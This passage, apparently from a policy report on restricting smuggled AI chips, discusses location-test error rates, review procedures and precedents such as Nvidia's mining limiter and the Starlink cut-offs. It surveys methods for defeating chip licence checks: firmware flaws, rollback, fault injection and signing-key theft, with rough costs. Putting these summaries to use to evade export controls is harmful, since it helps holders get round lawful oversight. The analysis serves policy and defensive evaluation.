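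Officials can therefore make a flag more reliable by using sales records and tips to choose which buyers to test, because diverted chips will then make up a larger share of the chips tested. If they test everyone, including customers with no history of trouble, a flag could be wrong about half the time.

Repeated testing increases the number of lawful chips that fail at least once. If a regulator tested every chip monthly and each lawful chip had a separate 1% chance of failing each time, about 11% of lawful chips would fail at least once in a year. If one failure led to automatic restriction, about 110,000 of every million lawful chips would be restricted.

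In practice, chips would fail in groups, because thousands of chips in one data centre share an internet connection and a single bad link could make all of them fail. Fewer owners would be affected, but one might lose an entire data centre at once, and the 9,700 lawful chips in the first example could all belong to one company.

### Review before restriction

With error rates anywhere near these, a failed location test should lead to an enquiry, not directly to a restriction. The regulator could first repeat the test at another time and from other landmarks. But a bad connection that caused one failure may well cause the next, so the regulator also needs another kind of evidence, such as an inspection or a record of a suspicious resale. A second check that was as accurate as the first, and whose errors were unrelated to the first's, would leave 24,300 diverted chips and only 97 lawful ones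 on the list.

The registered owner should also get a chance to respond. An honest owner can usually clear a chip by connecting it near a landmark server and letting it reply within a few milliseconds. Chips in Shenzhen could not reply that quickly, whatever documents their owner produced. A lawful owner with servers still in boxes might need several weeks, and a data centre that allows no outside connections would need a visit from an inspector.

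Waiting lets smugglers' customers keep using their chips. In the first example, a 30-day review would give them 810,000 chip-days of computing. Restricting every flagged chip immediately would instead take 291,000 chip-days from lawful owners, if correcting the mistakes took 30 days. A regulator that counted only computing power might prefer to restrict first. But 30 days is a small part of a chip's working life, and a wrongful shutdown could break contracts or ruin a training run.

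With offline licensing, the issuer could compromise by giving flagged chips seven-day licences, instead of 30- or 180-day ones, while it reviewed a case. An honest owner could keep working. If the issuer refused the next licence, a smuggler's customer would have at most about a week left, unless someone had saved up unused licences. However, an overworked issuer might treat a missing answer as a refusal, which would slow down a lawful owner's chips without anyone having decided to do so.

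Someone other than the official who made the accusation should decide whether to restrict the chips. Burga warned in Semiconductor Engineering that a body with the power to shut down chips might use it unilaterally even when the data about who should have them is inconsistent. The decision-maker should have to identify each chip, state the evidence and say why a bad connection or a faulty record is not the more likely explanation. The owner should be able to appeal to a separate reviewer, regardless of any remedies the courts might offer.

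The first penalty should be one that a successful appeal can reverse, such as a lapsed licence or a speed limit. The issuer also needs staff who can restore chips quickly, since a company with 9,700 idle chips could lose a lot of money while it waited for a hearing.

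## Could the people holding the chips remove the restriction?

A smuggler's customer who would lose an appeal can try to remove the restriction instead. The restriction has to withstand attacks by the person holding the chip, whereas most computer security protects a machine's owner from outsiders. The holder can open the server, control its power supply, choose its software and cut every outside connection. Someone with thousands of chips can also afford to ruin a few while practising, and the vendor never sees the failed attempts.

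The holder may not need to hide. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to avoid discovery from "openly adversarial" ones, who will spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. Reselling smuggled chips doesn't break Chinese law, so a well-funded data centre in China would be close to openly adversarial.

The licence issuer's main advantage is that one unlocked chip is of little use to an AI developer. Petrie therefore designed his embedded security blocks to prevent the unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. An attack that works once in a laboratory may be useless to someone who needs a whole cluster.

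### Ways to defeat a licence check

Signed firmware can still contain mistakes, because a signature only proves who issued it. A mistake might let a holder skip the licence check or run programs that never trigger it. In a sceptical essay on licence-checking chips, Rohlf (2024) notes that the protected software on existing chips often contains memory errors, partly because engineers usually write it in the programming language C. He expects a state to copy the firmware off a chip and search it for such errors.

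People holding the chips might get around the restriction by installing older firmware that lacks the licence check or contains a flaw the vendor has since fixed. Rollback protection blocks such firmware only on chips whose minimum allowed version someone has already raised. As Petrie warns, one flawed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips that nobody updated afterwards.

An attacker can try to cause a temporary error just as the chip checks the licence, by disturbing the power supply or aiming a laser at the chip. A laboratory might permanently rewire the check itself with a focused ion beam, a tool that semiconductor companies use to examine and edit circuits. An attacker might also tamper with the meter so that it undercounts use.

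In Petrie's main designs, extracting the keys from a chip would not remove its need for licences. The only licence key on the chip is the public one, which can't produce licences. Anyone who copied the chip's secret attestation key could impersonate the chip, for example in a location test.

Forging a licence without the issuer's secret key should be practically impossible, and a stolen licence works only on the chip it names. But someone who stole the secret key could produce unlimited valid licences. In the security-block design, the matching public key is part of the circuits, so the issuer could not replace it on chips already made. The manufacturer's firmware-signing key is just as valuable to an attacker, who might gain use of it by recruiting an employee.

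No AI chip with such a licence check is on sale, so nobody has published the cost of defeating the check. The entries below are rough judgements that draw on Petrie, Rohlf and Ansari.

| Attack | Skill | Cost | Result if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in signed firmware | Expert to find, modest to reuse | High once, then almost nothing per chip | Every chip with that firmware runs at full speed |
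| Returning to older firmware | Modest | Almost nothing | Every chip that still accepts the old version is free |
| Disturbing the chip during the check | Hardware specialist with commercial equipment | Labour on each chip, perhaps at every restart | One chip runs, possibly unreliably |
| Rewiring circuits | Semiconductor laboratory | Very high per chip | One chip runs, or the attempt destroys it |
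| Extracting a chip's secret key | Hardware specialist | Unknown for AI chips | Another machine can impersonate that chip |
| Stealing the licence-signing key | Spies, hackers or an insider | Unknown, paid once | Every chip that trusts the key can get licences |

### One chip at a time, or all at once

Some attacks in the table require new work on every chip, while others, once discovered, remove the restriction from every chip of a given model. Rohlf argues that a licence check is worthwhile only if the cost of defeating it rises at least in proportion to the number of chips.

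Suppose a per-chip attack costs $2,000 in labour each time, and a once-for-all attack costs $5 million to develop and nothing to repeat. The $2,000 is in the range of the Shenzhen workshops' repair fees, but the $5 million is only an illustration.

| | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Per-chip attack, total | $2 million | $200 million |
| Once-for-all attack, total | $5 million | $5 million |
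| Once-for-all attack, per chip | $5,000 | $50 |

The once-for-all attack becomes cheaper above 2,500 chips. At 100,000 chips it costs one-fortieth as much.

Many buyers would probably pay even for the per-chip attack. Its $2,000 cost would add 11–13% to the price of an H100 at the $15,000 to $18,000 implied by the two largest smuggling cases. TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans* gives a black-market price of $45,000 to $53,000, at which the attack would add about 4%.

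Having to attack each chip separately would be a stronger deterrent because of failures and delays. If one attempt in ten destroyed a $17,000 chip, the cost per freed chip would rise from $2,000 to about $4,100. The two repair workshops in BNN Bloomberg's report can handle 700 chips a month between them. At that rate, 100,000 chips would take about 12 years, or two years with a dozen workshops of the same average size. The repair trade could grow, but altering circuits inside a processor is much harder than replacing a fan or a memory chip.

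A physical attack on one chip can lead to a software attack that works on many. A laboratory might take a year and ruin several chips to extract the firmware from a single H100, then find a flaw in the firmware that it can exploit on every H100. The expense of physical attacks therefore doesn't show that removing the restriction from 100,000 chips would be expensive.

### What researchers have broken

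The most relevant recent attack is TEE.fail, which became public in October 2025 and targeted confidential computing on Intel and AMD server processors. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2026) built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. They used second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, and spent less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

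The attack worked because Intel's memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. By matching repeated patterns, the researchers recovered a secret attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false statements about what a server was running. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run GPU work without protection while appearing to have it. A related attack recovered signing keys from software on a protected AMD system.

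In a licensing scheme, an issuer that wants proof that a chip has new firmware or has used its earlier licences should therefore get the attestation from the chip itself, not from the server's processor. Even then, a dummy server could forward the request to a real chip elsewhere, so an inspector who tests servers in a warehouse should also disconnect them from the network or time their responses.

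Chuang and colleagues do not report extracting a GPU's own key, changing its firmware or forging a licence. A licence check inside the GPU would not rely on the Intel key they recovered. The same equipment would also be hard to use on an H100, whose main memory sits inside the chip's package rather than on removable modules. But the fall in cost from $170,000 to under $1,000 is a reason to distrust any estimate that attackers will need expensive equipment, including Petrie's suggestion that physical attacks on his firmware design might require it.

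Existing products have different aims from a licence check on a smuggled chip. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD plans no fix for the same reason, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). That position is defensible for a cloud company that guards its own buildings, but a licence check has to work even when the attacker controls the building.

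### What is known about Nvidia's own protections

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) at IBM and Ohio State University examined confidential computing on Nvidia's H100. They assigned one H100 to a protected virtual machine, recorded the messages between Nvidia's software and the chip, and tried to read the chip's control settings from the untrusted side.

Much of what researchers found on Nvidia's H100 would help a licence check. Nvidia puts a unique secret key in each chip's fuses during manufacturing, and several small processors on the chip start in sequence, with checks on the signed firmware. With the protection on, 99.78% of about 4.2 million reads of the control area returned zeros. But 1,042 locations returned nonzero values, and Nvidia has not published what most of its control settings do.

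The researchers also found that some of the information sent with commands to the chip was unencrypted. Someone who controlled the server could track the commands and perhaps cause the chip to repeat or skip some of them. If a licensing scheme relied on the driver to report how much work a chip had done, a weakness like this might let the holder falsify the count. The counter and the licence check should therefore stay inside the chip.

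Gu and colleagues did not show that an H100 will run unsigned firmware, but they mostly observed the start-up process and did not attack it. They also excluded sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe its wiring. The study therefore supports Petrie's claim that the H100 has the necessary parts, but provides little evidence that those parts would resist a determined owner. According to a RAND report quoted by Ansari, the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

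According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 leaves its memory and its direct links to other GPUs unencrypted, while the B100, from the later Blackwell generation, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that includes encrypted links between several GPUs. Encrypted links remove one obstacle to limiting which chips can work together. But this encryption is an option for customers who want privacy, and a link restriction would need a version that the holder could not turn off.

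A single flaw can also affect many chips at once. In February 2025 Google found that AMD processors used an insecure method to check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, the flaw let an attacker load malicious microcode. These were not AI chips and had no licence check, but a similar mistake in an AI chip's signature check could let the chip's holder load firmware that omits the licensing code. The same firmware would work on every chip with the mistake.

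### Making removal harder

Anti-tamper packaging is meant to make physical attacks slower and riskier. O'Gara and colleagues describe an enclosure lined with a fine electrical mesh. If someone cuts the mesh, the device erases a key that the chip needs to start. Some commercial devices for storing secret keys already erase them this way. Under more drastic proposals, tampering would blow fuses or burn the chip with a thin layer of reactive metal.

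Adapting this to AI chips would be difficult. Each chip draws hundreds of watts, and the enclosure has to let the heat out without leaving openings for tools. It may also need a battery to detect tampering while the server is unplugged, as it is during smuggling. O'Gara and colleagues suggest avoiding the need for a battery by deriving a key from tiny physical variations in the enclosure, so that damage would make the key impossible to recover. They also say that nobody has tested existing anti-tamper methods extensively on these chips.

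False alarms could rule out the harsher responses to tampering, such as destroying the chip. If each chip had one false alarm per century on average, a data centre with 10,000 chips would have about 100 a year. An owner could tolerate requesting 100 new licences much more easily than losing 100 chips. Enclosures would also make ordinary repairs harder.

Petrie's design relies on having many security blocks instead of a protective enclosure. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against attacks that measure power use or deliberately cause errors. This seems fixable, since 10,000 blocks with three times as many transistors each would still use only about 1.5% of an H100's transistors. A flaw shared by all the blocks would be more serious, because the same attack could defeat every copy. Petrie recommends mixing several designs, including some that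 use different cryptography or none at all.

Unique keys limit the damage from extraction, because a key taken from one chip does not unlock another. They don't help against a flaw in firmware that all the chips share. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes location checks that identify GPUs by physical differences between them instead of by stored keys. The method was up to 100% accurate in small-scale tests. It might reveal that a different chip was answering a location test, but it would not stop anyone from removing a speed limit.

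A vendor's fix for a firmware flaw is useful mainly for chips that still need new licences. The issuer could refuse licences to any chip that had not installed the fix, which would push lawful owners to update quickly. Someone who had already used the flaw to remove the licence check would have no reason to install it. The fix would still protect chips that had not yet left the factory, so smugglers might have to find another flaw for the next shipment.

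Short licences reduce the value of a stolen licence and give an attacker who needs to study a running chip less time to do so. But once an attacker has removed the check, a seven-day licence offers no more protection than a 180-day one.

Chip companies also replace their products every couple of years. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if each generation fixes the flaws found in the last, an attacker has to find new ones. But all the older chips with the original flaws remain unrestricted, and they may be useful for years.

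### Would imperfect protection deter a large data centre?

Supporters of chip security often reply that protection doesn't have to be perfect to deter the most important buyers. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* (2025) argues that location verification would strongly deter large data centres because they would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This argument is reasonable for location checks that depend on a separate key in each chip. It applies to a functionality restriction only if removing the restriction also takes separate work on each chip.

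If an attack only has to be developed once to work on every chip, larger buyers can spread its cost over more chips. A $5 million attack would add about 0.3% to the cost of 100,000 H100s, which would sell for $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion, but around 30% to the cost of 1,000. The restriction would therefore deter small buyers more than large ones, at least until someone began selling the method.

Large operators' one weakness is their need for reliability. Training a large model may tie up thousands of chips for weeks, and a bypass that occasionally fails on one chip could interrupt the whole job. Petrie's security blocks would make this problem worse, because an operator who disabled most of them but missed a few might not notice the wrong calculations until they had ruined the model. A clean firmware bypass would avoid both problems.

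A firmware licence check would arrive first, but it would probably give the least protection against the largest buyers, because one flaw might defeat it on every chip that uses it. Embedded blocks or hardened enclosures, which might force attackers to work on each chip separately, would come years later. Until then, firmware licensing could still stop buyers who can neither break it themselves nor buy a way around it.

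### A state-backed opponent

Ansari divides attackers into companies avoiding costs or rules, well-resourced non-state groups, and states. He thinks existing techniques can in principle defend against companies, which would mostly look for weaknesses in software. Non-state groups could buy equipment to measure a chip's power use or disrupt its power supply, though he expects them to attack selected chips rather than work on an industrial scale.

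States can open chips, probe them and edit their circuits. Ansari argues that doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible even for a state, but Rohlf says that physical attacks are usually within reach of a state that can get many devices to practise on. They are partly answering different questions. Ansari is probably right that China would not rewire 100,000 chips by hand, but it wouldn't need to if its laboratories found one flaw in the firmware.

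Chinese engineers could study the licence check on lawfully bought machines if future chips approved for sale to China had the same check as smuggled ones. Washington has already approved sales of the H200 to China. Rohlf also expects states to target the source code and the computers of the engineers who write it. He accepts that Apple's Secure Enclave, the iPhone's security processor, has largely withstood attack in recent years, but thinks a state would invest far more in escaping export controls than anyone has in breaking into iPhones.

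To deal with tampering by states, Ansari proposes making it leave evidence, as nuclear inspectors do with seals on equipment. That suits a treaty with inspections, but a restriction on smuggled chips in China must withstand the tampering itself.

Ansari considers sabotage of the supply chain the more serious threat from a state, because one hidden change during design, manufacturing or packaging could affect an entire production run. Petrie proposes that auditors check the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips. They could catch a change made to every chip, but would find it harder to recognise a flaw that looks like an honest mistake.

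A firmware licence should be expected only to delay a state-backed buyer, and the length of the delay is unknown. Embedded security blocks might last longer, but they exist only as a design. Petrie wants researchers with no ties to chip companies to attack his firmware scheme before anyone relies on it. The blocks should be tested in the same way, and the testers should have the chips in hand, enough spares to destroy some, and a budget closer to a state's than to the $1,000 that was enough for the TEE.fail attack.

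## What happened when other products were disabled remotely?

Nobody has tested a licence check for AI chips on owners who want to remove it, but Nvidia built a speed limit into some of its gaming chips in 2021, and programmers spent more than a year working to defeat it. Other companies have blocked smuggled satellite terminals and looted televisions, and a group of Polish hackers accuses a manufacturer of secretly locking trains it had sold.

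### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 Nvidia's GeForce graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. Miners earn coins by making a card repeat one kind of calculation as fast as possible, and the card's speed at this is its hash rate. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the driver for the new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia wanted gamers to get the cards, and it launched a separate line of processors for miners.

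Nvidia told the technology press that the limiter was "not just a driver thing", according to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*. The driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware had to complete a secure handshake, and signature checks blocked altered drivers and firmware. Petrie's firmware licence would also depend on signed code.

Nvidia itself broke the limiter less than three weeks after the card went on sale. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that a test version of the driver left out part of the limiting code. The cards accepted the driver because it carried a genuine Nvidia signature. Nvidia withdrew it, but copies were already circulating and had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, industrial miners preferred Linux, and some of the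 other checks still worked.

Until then, every driver for the RTX 3060 had contained the limiter, so owners had no unrestricted version to go back to. Cards Nvidia had sold earlier did have unrestricted drivers, and Nvidia did not limit them. In May 2021 it extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the boxes would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label and that cards people had already bought would keep their full speed. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* puts limited cards at over 80% of that quarter's GeForce shipments from the same generation, but does not give the number of cards.

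Meanwhile, programmers worked to defeat the limiter itself. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*, one mining program recovered up to 70% of a card's full speed, and another used the remaining 30% to mine a second currency at the same time. In May 2022 NiceHash, a mining company, released software that removed the limit completely on almost every affected model. When Tom's Hardware tried it on an RTX 3080 Ti, the hash rate rose from 77 million calculations a second to about 108–110 million.

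Two models released in 2022 had a revised limiter that worked at first. Within weeks, NiceHash announced that it had restored them to 90% of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*. O'Gara and colleagues hope that fixing old flaws in each new generation will make attackers start again, but the revised limiter delayed attackers only briefly.

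The limiter may not have put many miners off. PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs* quotes NiceHash as saying it "did not discourage miners at all". NiceHash makes its money from mining, so it is not a neutral source, but the claim is plausible given what a card could earn. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 made around $5 a day in profit. At its list price of $329, it would pay for itself in about 66 days. At half speed, that would take at least twice as long, but a patient miner might still buy one.

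Ethereum stopped relying on mining on 15 September 2022, and about a month later Nvidia released a driver without its crypto-mining limiter. PC Gamer tested the driver on an RTX 3080 Ti and measured a rise from 75 million to over 103 million calculations a second (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, 2022).

This is the closest case to an AI chip restriction, since it involved the same company and similar protections. It is also an example of an attack that someone develops once and everyone can then use. One download unlocked almost every model and required no special skill. People did this for cards that cost a few hundred dollars. At the prices implied by the two largest smuggling cases, an H100 costs roughly 50 times as much as an RTX 3060.

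An AI chip licence would have some advantages over the mining limiter. The limiter had to recognise one kind of calculation and leave games at full speed, so programmers could disguise the work. A licence check applies to all work, so disguising it would not help. A chip slowed to 1% of its normal speed is also worth much less to its holder than one slowed to 50%, though that gives the holder more reason to attack the check.

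Even this limiter delayed a full bypass until about 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, only four months or so before Ethereum mining ended. A licence check that held for 14 months on a new AI chip would last more than half of the roughly two years before the next generation arrives. But a state laboratory might work faster than NiceHash did, and a partial bypass might come much sooner.

In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen at least a terabyte of data from Nvidia and threatened to release it unless the company removed the limiter, according to PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*. A licence issuer's signing key would be a more valuable target for thieves.

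### Cutting off Starlink terminals

SpaceX's Starlink terminals connect to the internet through the company's satellites. US sanctions forbid their sale to Russia, but Russian forces in Ukraine had reportedly deployed thousands of them by early 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Smugglers bought the terminals on the black market in Central Asia, according to *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff* (Thubron, 2026). People in third countries then activated the accounts in their own names, according to *No connection* (The Insider, 2026). Russian forces had also begun mounting terminals on attack drones, because a satellite link is hard to jam.

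By 31 January 2026, SpaceX and the Ukrainian government had made Starlink terminals over Ukraine lose their signal if they moved faster than 90 km/h, which affected drones. Ukraine then set up a list of approved terminals. Soldiers registered theirs through DELTA, a military system, and civilians used public service centres or the state services portal. On 5 February, SpaceX cut off unlisted terminals, according to OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw.

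This disabled the devices almost at once. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) report in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* that a source at Ukraine's General Staff told CNN "all Russian Starlinks" along the front had gone down. Russian military bloggers also described outages, and one said that Russian forces had no alternative for the moment.

The effect on the fighting is less clear. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister called the cut-off a "catastrophe" for Russia, but officers at the front described a more mixed picture in the Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*. One said that Russian assaults had slowed but not stopped, and a drone operator thought the cut-off would buy Ukraine only a few weeks. The Institute for the Study of War (2026), a Washington think tank, judged that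 the cut-off was already weakening Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines. The Insider reports that Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in under a week, in its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023. The timing suggests a connection, but other things also affect an offensive.

Russian forces tried to get back on the list by advertising for civilians in Ukraine who would register terminals in their own names, according to Thubron. Smugglers could similarly use a front company to get AI chip licences.

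Others looked for substitutes. The Insider expected Russia to lay cables and old-fashioned telephone lines, but thought it would struggle to quickly find anything as good as Starlink. Kolomychenko (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argued that Russia could replace Starlink. *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026) reports that by October Ukraine had named 49 Russian and Belarusian firms that it said were building Rassvet, a Russian satellite network meant to rival Starlink.

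The list also cut off some of the people it was meant to protect. A Ukrainian officer, Tetiana Chornovol, wrote that two of her combat positions had lost their connection, and her unit brought in another system. The defence minister's adviser said soldiers had problems if they had not submitted lists of their privately bought terminals.

Within nine months, a speed limit like the one that had stopped smuggled terminals was also stopping drones used by Ukraine, an authorized customer. On 14 October 2026, Ukraine's military command reported that drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, were losing their connections above 160 km/h. The limit fell to 60–80 km/h the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Several operations failed. Sources quoted in Western media blamed the Trump administration, which was in a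 dispute with President Zelensky, though Meduza says it is unclear how the White House was making the decisions. In *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis*, Khimich (2026) did not expect a quick resolution.

Starlink's success only partly applies to AI chips. A terminal is useless without SpaceX's satellites, so SpaceX could cut it off without changing the terminal or relying on its holder to install an update. An AI chip in a data centre needs electricity and cooling but no network run by its maker, so the maker cannot cut it off in the same way.

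The list of approved terminals is a more useful precedent. SpaceX did not have to find each smuggled terminal, because any unregistered terminal stopped working. Offline licensing works the same way, and it would also require lawful owners to register. The Starlink case suggests that some will be late, even when they have an urgent reason to register.

### Looted televisions

In August 2021 Samsung said it would block televisions looted from its Cato Ridge distribution centre in South Africa during riots that July. When someone connects a Samsung television to the internet, the system checks its serial number against a list on Samsung's servers and disables the set if it finds a match, according to NewsDay. Stuff (2021) notes that most sets need a connection during first-time setup, so a thief could not easily avoid the check.

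Samsung had built the blocking function into its TVs before the thefts. It wanted to prevent a second-hand market in stolen sets, and said that rightful owners with valid proof of purchase could still use theirs, according to Digital TV News' *TV Block Function implemented on Samsung TVs in South Africa* (2021). Nobody outside Samsung seems to know how many sets the looters took (MobileSyrup gives the number as unknown) or how many Samsung blocked. The mechanism looks sound, but no published figures show how well it worked.

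Samsung's problem was much easier than a chip regulator's. The televisions all came from one warehouse, which presumably had a record of its stock, so Samsung could be fairly sure which serial numbers to block. A looter with one television had little reason to hire an engineer to unblock it, since few engineers would do the job for the price of a television. A data centre with thousands of H100s has the money, and probably the staff, to try to get around a block. It can also set up its chips without contacting Nvidia, unless a licence check requires it to.

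### Polish trains that would not start

According to *Hacking a train* (Titterington, 2024), Koleje Dolnośląskie, a railway operator in south-west Poland, bought 11 Impuls trains from the manufacturer Newag around 2019. When the trains were due for a major service, an independent workshop, SPS, got the work. Several of them then would not run, though the mechanics could find nothing wrong with them.

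The operator had to cut its timetable because its six longest trains were out of service, and passengers had to squeeze into shorter trains. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* reports that each day a train stood in the workshop cost SPS more than $1,000 in penalties, or over $60,000 per train in two months. Newag blamed a "safety system", but there was no mention of one in Newag's 20,000 pages of instructions. INCIBE's *Polish hackers repair trains deliberately blocked by manufacturer* reports that SPS hired members of Dragon Sector, a Polish hacking group, who got the trains running after analysing their software for two months.

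PC Gamer reports that the hackers described several locks at a conference in December 2023. One locked a train that had gone more than ten days without running at 60 km/h or more for at least three minutes. The hackers believed it was meant for trains in a rival's workshop, but it also locked others. They said the manufacturer then lengthened the period to 21 days and added geofencing, so that the lock applied at certain places, including an SPS workshop. One train also had a check tied to a service date in November 2021.

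Newag denies that it blocked the trains on purpose. It demanded that the operator take the repaired trains out of service because "hacked" trains might be unsafe, a claim that 404 Media says it could not substantiate. In a court case that began in August 2024, Newag is seeking almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million) from SPS and the hackers for copyright infringement. Newag acknowledged in that case that the hackers had not modified the software (rysiek, 2024, *Newag admits*), which makes its earlier safety warning harder to believe.

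If the hackers' account is right, these locks worked inside the machine and needed no command from outside. In that respect they resemble an AI chip restriction, and Starlink does not. They also show that such a lock may give little protection against a holder who can study the machine for as long as it takes. Dragon Sector defeated them without help from the manufacturer or the backing of a state. A good licence check would be harder to beat than a hidden lock, because its strength would depend on signatures and secret keys rather than on nobody finding it.

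The ten-day rule also illustrates a risk for honest chip owners. A train that stands still may be out of use rather than in a rival's workshop, just as a chip that misses a location test may not have been smuggled.

### Tractors and chipmaking machines

Supporters of remote disabling sometimes cite the 27 farm machines, worth almost $5 million, that Russian troops took from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, in 2022. *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* (Fylyppov and Lister, CNN) reports that the thieves moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya, then found that they had been locked remotely.

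The account comes from a single Ukrainian businessman, and later reports disagree about who locked the machines. The trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) says it was the dealer, Agrotek, while Bossinakis, in LADbible, says it was John Deere. The Drive (2022) notes that the reports it reviewed did not identify who was responsible. The businessman told CNN that the people holding the machines were trying to break the locks, but there is no reliable account of whether they succeeded.

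If the story is true, the machines were still connected after they left Melitopol, since GPS tracked them as far as a village in Chechnya. But a smuggled AI chip travels with its power off and can stay offline afterwards, so a command to disable it might never reach it.

Some chipmaking machines can reportedly be disabled remotely, but none of the reports describes anyone doing it. Bloomberg's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) cites unnamed sources who said that the Dutch manufacturer ASML and its customer TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, could disable the most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely. The reports do not show whether this would work against an occupier who had cut the connection. TSMC, which has the machines, also appears to be part of the plan, whereas a smuggler's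 customer would resist having its chips disabled.

### Why a chip is harder to shut out than a terminal

The four cases with enough evidence to compare differ on the points that matter most for a smuggled AI chip. The table's bottom row describes a future chip with offline licensing.

| Product | Does it need a live service? | Was the restriction built in before sale? | Did holders have the skill and motive to undo it? | Were lawful users hit? |
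|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia graphics cards | No | Yes | Yes, through software that others wrote | Yes, by design: it slowed owners who mined lawfully |
| Starlink terminals | Yes | The network needed no special lock on the terminal | Strong motive, but they could not change SpaceX's network | Yes, some Ukrainian units |
| Samsung televisions | For first set-up, on most sets | Yes | Probably little of either | None reported |
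| Newag trains | No | In the trains' own software, according to the hackers | Yes, once the workshop hired experts | Yes, the operator and its passengers |
| Licensed AI chip | Only to get new licences | Yes | Yes, possibly with a state's help | Likely, through late or refused licences |

The Starlink case went best for the company imposing the restriction, mainly because SpaceX can refuse service from a part of its network that the terminal's holder cannot physically access. Even a hacked terminal still needs SpaceX to accept its connection. With offline licensing, the issuer decides whether to grant a licence, but the chip enforces that decision while in the holder's possession, so a holder who removes the licence check has a fully working chip.

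Nvidia's attestation certificates are more like the Starlink arrangement, because a confidential computing customer checks them on its own computer. However, they matter only to chip holders who have such customers.

Building in a restriction before sale seems necessary for a device that can work on its own, but the Nvidia and Newag cases suggest that it is far from enough. In both cases, people who had the device removed the restriction with ordinary programming and analysis, without the semiconductor laboratory that a physical attack on a chip might need. The televisions look like a success partly because the typical person holding one probably never tried to remove the restriction. Large buyers of smuggled chips are much more like the miners and the train workshop than like the looters.

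Lawful users suffered in most of these cases, but how badly depended on how quickly they could get their devices working again. One Ukrainian drone pilot said that his unit had registered its terminal immediately and that everything was fine. The Polish workshop could not ask Newag to unlock the trains, because Newag did not admit that the locks existed, so it needed hackers to get them running, which took two months. Owners of AI chips would be in a position much closer to the pilot's if they knew about the licence and could contact an issuer that responded.

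## Who could lawfully disable a chip in another country?

A diverted AI chip usually belongs to someone who paid for it. The first buyer paid the vendor or a server maker, and the present holder may have bought the chip from someone else without knowing its history. A breach of export law does not return ownership to Nvidia. Samsung was in a different position when it blocked televisions that looters had taken from its own warehouse, because the people holding them had no right to them.

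No court appears to have ruled on whether anyone may disable a diverted AI chip in another country. The answer would depend largely on whether the actor was a vendor relying on its contract, a vendor obeying BIS, or a US agency acting by itself. Even if disabling the chip were lawful in the United States, it could be a crime in the country where the chip is located.

### A vendor relying on its contract

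A vendor's biggest problem under US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. One provision applies to anyone who knowingly transmits a program or command and so "intentionally causes damage without authorization, to a protected computer". Damage includes making a system unavailable, and a computer abroad can count as protected if its use affects American commerce. Shao (2026), a law student writing on the Chip Security Act, thinks the CFAA's definitions may be broad enough to cover chips themselves. Shao wants to use the law against people who obtain chips improperly, but a chip's owner could also use it against a vendor.

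The closest US cases concern printers. In September 2016 some HP printers began rejecting other companies' ink cartridges, allegedly because of an HP firmware update, and the printers' owners sued. In *San Miguel et al v. HP Inc* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the claims that HP had accessed the printers without authorization, since the owners admitted that HP was allowed to send updates. But it let the damage claim go ahead because the owners said they had never agreed to an update that would disable their printers, and at that stage the judge had to assume this was true. The parties later settled.

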